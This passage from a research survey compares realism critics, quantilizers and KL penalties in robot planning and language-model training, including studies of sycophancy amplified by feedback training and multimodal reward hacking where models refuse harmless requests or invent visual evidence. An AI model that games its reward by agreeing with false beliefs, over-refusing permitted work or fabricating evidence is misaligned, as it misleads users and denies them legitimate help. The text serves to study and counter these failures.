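| 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Without the critic, stronger selection helps at first, but eventually only exploits remain. The critic here accepts 1% of the exploits, so selection can be much stronger before only exploits remain. Since the quantilizer does not climb either score, the gradient argument doesn't apply to it.

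However, the base distribution must already succeed fairly often. If only one candidate in a billion is a success, a quantilizer that finds it reliably needs a $q$ of about one in a billion, and the bound then allows disasters to become a billion times as likely. Shah raised the same difficulty with novel plans. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Quantilizing each of 20 successive actions with $q = 0.1$ could make some sequence of actions $10^{20}$ times as likely, although an engineer can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans instead.

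### When unfamiliar inputs look probable

The calculations so far assume that the critic gives most unrealistic inputs low scores. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) tested this for models that estimate $p(x)$, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Image models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The effect appeared in several types of generative model. Models trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to new photographs of house numbers.

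Part of the explanation is that the house-number images have similar average pixel values to the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they lie near the middle of the distribution. In many dimensions, the middle can have a high density and yet contain almost no real examples. For example, if 1,000 independent numbers are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the point of highest density is all zeros, and its log-density is about 500 nats higher than that of a typical draw. But the squared distance of a draw from that point averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, so draws essentially never land near it.

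Maximising $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$ rewards an optimiser for moving towards such points. Distance penalties like the one Miao and colleagues used can have the same weakness, because an answer exactly at the centre of the reference distribution would pass no matter how abnormal it was.

Later researchers proposed corrections. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) argued that features such as an image's background dominate its likelihood. They trained a second generative model on deliberately corrupted data, so that it mainly learned those features, and used the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods as the score. This score separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly on a test where plain likelihood had done worse than guessing. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves proposed testing for *typicality*, which flags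 a group of inputs if their average likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. The test is less informative about a single input, which is what a planner usually has to judge.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raised the deeper problem that a probability density depends on the units and coordinates used to describe an input. Stretching one region of the space lowers the density there without changing how often anything in it occurs, so a reversible change of coordinates can alter which of two inputs has the higher density. Even a model with no estimation error would therefore need a sensible choice of representation before its density could measure realism.

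Discriminators avoid estimating $p(x)$ but depend on the negative examples used to train them. These tests also evaluated the proposed corrections to likelihood on fixed sets of unfamiliar data, not against an optimiser searching for inputs that the corrected score would accept.

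## How the robotics and language-model cases compare

"Plausible" has meant something different in almost every case so far. For the placement planner, a plausible scene looked like objects at rest. For a language model, a plausible text was one that the reference policy might have written. The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | What the optimiser searches | What the goal scorer sees | What "plausible" means | Critic's negatives | What adapts during training | What measures the true outcome |
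|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICE | Robot actions, carried out | States or camera images | No critic | No critic (the goal classifier uses the policy's own states) | Goal classifier | Simulator or robot trial |
| Paxton and colleagues' planner | Imagined object positions | Points on two objects | Like scenes at rest in a simulator | Those scenes with one object shifted at random | Nothing | Simulator, robot trial |
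| Chen and colleagues' HaWMPO | Robot actions in imagined video | Generated frames | Close to what a camera would have recorded | The video model's own predictions, graded against recordings | Policy only | Simulator, robot trial |
| GABO | Numerical codes for designs | The same codes | Like past designs | The optimiser's own proposals | Critic | Formula, simulator or another learned model |
| *CriticHack* | Robot actions, carried out | Eight frames and an instruction | No critic | No critic | Policy only | Simulator, robot trial |
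| KL penalty on text | Texts | Prompt and answer | Likely under the reference policy | None needed | Policy; sometimes the reward model | Usually a larger reward model or another language model |
| Miao and colleagues' distance penalty | Texts | A compressed form of the answer | Close to the reference policy's answers | None needed | Policy only | GPT-4 |

The last column affects how much to trust the results. A simulator can measure how far a drawer opened without any learned judge, but most of the text experiments use another language model as the judge, and it may share some of the reward model's errors.

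### Physics as an outside standard

Robot critics learn from examples, just as text critics do. Chen and colleagues describe the score that their hallucination critic learns to predict as a proxy, not a guarantee of physical validity. In robotics, though, physics provides a way to find out when the critic is wrong. Paxton and colleagues could release an object in the simulator and see whether it stayed put, which did not depend on anyone's judgement of the scene.

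An ordinary written answer has no equivalent test. In one example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. One answer agrees and says the body converts the tissue, while another corrects the user. Both are fluent, and the false one repeats a common misconception, so a critic that measures resemblance to existing text is unlikely to score it lower. A collection of trusted medical texts might help, but only if it covered this claim and the critic compared claims as well as style.

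Computer code and formal proofs are exceptions, because a program can run the code or check the proof. Shapira and colleagues regard a reward that favours wrong answers in these settings as a faulty specification, which a correct checker would fix. Reward models for ordinary conversation are supposed to reflect people's preferences, so if people prefer agreeable answers, a well-trained reward model will favour them too.

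Whether a robot has succeeded depends on what its user wants, which can't be determined from physics alone. The simulator in the drawer experiments could report the outcome because the researchers had specified which drawer had to open and how far. If the instruction were "make the table look nice", a person would have to judge the result, much as with an essay.

### Imagined inputs and real ones

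Paxton and colleagues' planner moves an object in its imagined scene by shifting the object's points to new coordinates, which doesn't prevent a mug from passing through a box. A video model is more restricted because it has learned from recordings in which objects collide and fall, though it still invents some events. A policy that controls a physical robot can't produce an impossible scene, but it can produce a misleading image, for example by leaving the robot's arm between the camera and the object.

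In these experiments, a realism critic helped most where the search had the most freedom. It raised the number of stable placements from 25 to 71 in 100 scenes in the placement planner, and raised average success by 2.8 percentage points in HaWMPO. A realism critic would have little to detect in *CriticHack*'s wrong-drawer videos, which are already physically realistic. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish a trend, but a realism critic can only remove errors that look unrealistic, and imagined inputs contain more of them.

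Text resembles a real robot attempt in that the reward model scores the same answer that the user receives, with no simulation in between. The answer may be nonsense, but it cannot be physically impossible, as two objects in the same place would be. It can still describe impossible events, and a critic that only measures how likely the words are may fail to detect them.

### The reference policy as a constraint

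A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing before anyone optimises it against a reward, so a KL penalty can discourage gibberish from the first training step. Many robot planners have no prior this good. The closest equivalent in the placement planner is the pose prior, but it guides only the first round of the search, and later rounds can move away from it without penalty.

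The version of the planner most similar to one with a KL penalty used the prior as its cost instead of the discriminator. It produced more stable placements than the version with neither, but far fewer than the version with the discriminator. In this task, a prior over where objects usually sit was less useful than a discriminator trained to detect bad placements.

The difference between the fields is shrinking, because many robot policies now start by imitating demonstrations. HaWMPO's training objective includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy, and the main drawer policy in *CriticHack* also began with supervised training. But both policies were weaker starting points than a modern language model. HaWMPO's policy failed about half the time before reinforcement learning.

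The two cases also differ in what the KL penalty constrains. For a chatbot, it applies to the same words that the reward model scores, whereas in HaWMPO it applies to the robot's actions, and the reward model scores images that the video model generates from them. Closing the gripper just beside a cup may be quite common under the reference policy, so the penalty can stay small even if the video model falsely shows the cup in the gripper. The hallucination critic scores the images, so it can catch this error.

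### How feedback training amplifies agreement

The growth rule for wrong-object failures also applies to *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for this case.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let $p$ be the initial share of agreeing answers. Let $M_A$ and $M_C$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing and correcting answers, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy under that penalty changes the share of agreement by

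$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,\frac{M_A - M_C}{p M_A + (1-p) M_C}.$$

Agreement therefore grows exactly when $M_A > M_C$, which under weak optimisation means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If $M_A = 1.5$ and $M_C = 1$, agreement rises from 20% to about 27%, but a model that starts at 1% reaches only about 1.5%.

When a prompt contains a false belief, the language model can either agree with it or correct it, so more agreement always means less correction. In the drawer task, however, successes and wrong-object failures could increase together. A developer who measured accuracy on prompts with false beliefs would notice the sycophancy, but an average over all kinds of prompts might hide it.

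Best-of-n selection follows a similar rule, but the answers with the highest rewards matter even more. If $U$ is the share of initial answers that score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by $nU^{n-1}$. With $n = 16$, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Agreement increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones.

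Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the people who compare answers. If the reward model fits those comparisons perfectly, the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing one. That average can be negative even when people choose the agreeing answer more than half the time. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers each have a 65% chance of beating a correction, and the other 20% each have only a 5% chance. People then choose agreement in 53% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so agreement gets the lower average reward.

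The researchers tested the condition with questions from general-knowledge benchmarks. The user suggested a wrong answer in some prompts and challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" in others. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

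Agreeing with the user had a higher average reward than correcting them on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The researchers then ran best-of-n selection with a different language model. As predicted, when $n$ increased, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on prompts where correction had scored higher.

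The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers used an existing model and did not control the reward it was trained on.

The 30% to 40% figure has limitations too. The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the reward models may give higher scores to an encouraging tone. The researchers did not control for the answers' length or strength of sentiment. The reward models are also small and public, so the figure may not apply to those commercial developers use.

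The robot experiments tested the size of the change as well as its direction. *CriticHack* compared predicted and measured changes in 26 settings of its simpler set-up, where training only chose among fixed noise sequences. The rank correlation for wrong-object failures was .89, where 1 would mean the predictions ranked every setting correctly.

However, the two failures may need different remedies. Robometer failed to identify which drawer the instruction named, so training it on videos of the wrong drawer should help. A sycophantic reward model may accurately reproduce its annotators' preferences, in which case more comparisons from the same annotators would not remove the bias.

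Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief. When $M_A > M_C$, the penalty is

$$\lambda = \beta \log\frac{M_A}{M_C}.$$

In the example above, with $\beta = 1$, the penalty is about 0.41 and agreement stays at 20%. The researchers prove that, among all policies that do not increase agreement, the resulting policy is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce. The penalty prevents an increase in agreement but does not reduce the existing 20%.

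The researchers did not test the correction, which requires a detector that recognises agreement. This would usually be another learned model. They warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a policy optimised against an imperfect detector could exploit its errors. For example, the policy might learn to support a false belief through selective framing without ever saying that the user is right. A plausibility critic checks for anything unusual rather than for one known failure, but it also has to remain accurate when a policy is optimised against it.

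### Right answers with invented evidence

Models that answer questions about images fall between the robot and text cases, because they produce text but some of their claims can be checked against the image. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about a chart correctly but supports the answer with made-up visual details. A reward that checks only the final answer would accept this response, and a critic that checks only fluency probably would too.

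The researchers divide the exploits they found into three categories:

- *Decision hacking* is choosing the wrong kind of response because the reward favours it, such as refusing harmless requests.
- *Evidence hacking* is mentioning visual details to earn credit without basing the answer on the image.
- *Reward-form hacking* is repeating a high-scoring template whatever the input.

The trained models were open vision-language models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Their main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the model chose correctly. It gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it, but only 1.5 for answering a harmless request and −1.5 for refusing it.

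With these numbers, a model that can't tell harmless requests from risky ones earns more by refusing whenever the chance that a request is risky exceeds one third. The main training set had 415 harmless requests and 234 risky ones, so 36% were risky. Leaving aside small adjustments for length and repetition, refusing everything would earn an average of 0.12 points, while answering everything would earn −0.12.

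A much larger, 235-billion-parameter vision-language model judged how many of the trained models' responses were exploits. With the simplest reward, the rate was 42.6% for the smallest model and 18.3% for the largest. A better reward, which also gave credit for using the same words as a reference answer, lowered the rates to 25.5% and 11.9%. When the smallest model was trained and tested on a mix that included ambiguous requests, its rates rose to 48.1% with the simplest reward and 30.6% with the better one.

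Averages hid some of the harm here as well. With the better reward, the largest model's responses improved slightly on average, but the judge gave 26.4% of them a lower score than the same model's responses from before reinforcement learning.

Training also included a KL penalty, which did not prevent the unnecessary refusals. One likely reason is that refusals were already normal for the reference policy. They were the target response in 294 of the 2,439 examples used to fine-tune it, so producing more of them would have raised the penalty only slightly. The robot's initial policy similarly already opened the wrong drawer fairly often.

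The researchers then added a check on visual evidence. A vision-language model had listed the objects and features in each training image beforehand, and the reward increased for mentioning them and decreased for unsupported words. The exploit rate rose at all four model sizes, for example from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest and from 11.9% to 14.1% for the largest. Each increase is only about 7 to 11 of the 320 test questions, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single result.

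This check compares only words, so "the knife is left of the cup" and "the cup is left of the knife" would earn the same credit for evidence, even though they make opposite claims. Robometer had a similar weakness when it confused one drawer with another.

On chart questions, the researchers used a vision-language model to check whether the image supported the response, and the exploit rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that evidence checks help only if they are reliable. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in their tasks as well as their checks. The same vision-language model also judged the results, so the trained model may have learned to produce responses that this model accepts. The improvement needs to be confirmed by people or a different model.

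The published rates also do not show how often models invent evidence. The researchers give no separate rate for each category, and the judge's criteria for the main task mostly concern unnecessary refusals and generic responses. Researchers could measure invented evidence by redrawing the chart with different values and asking the question again. If the model still cited the old values, it could not have read them from the new chart.
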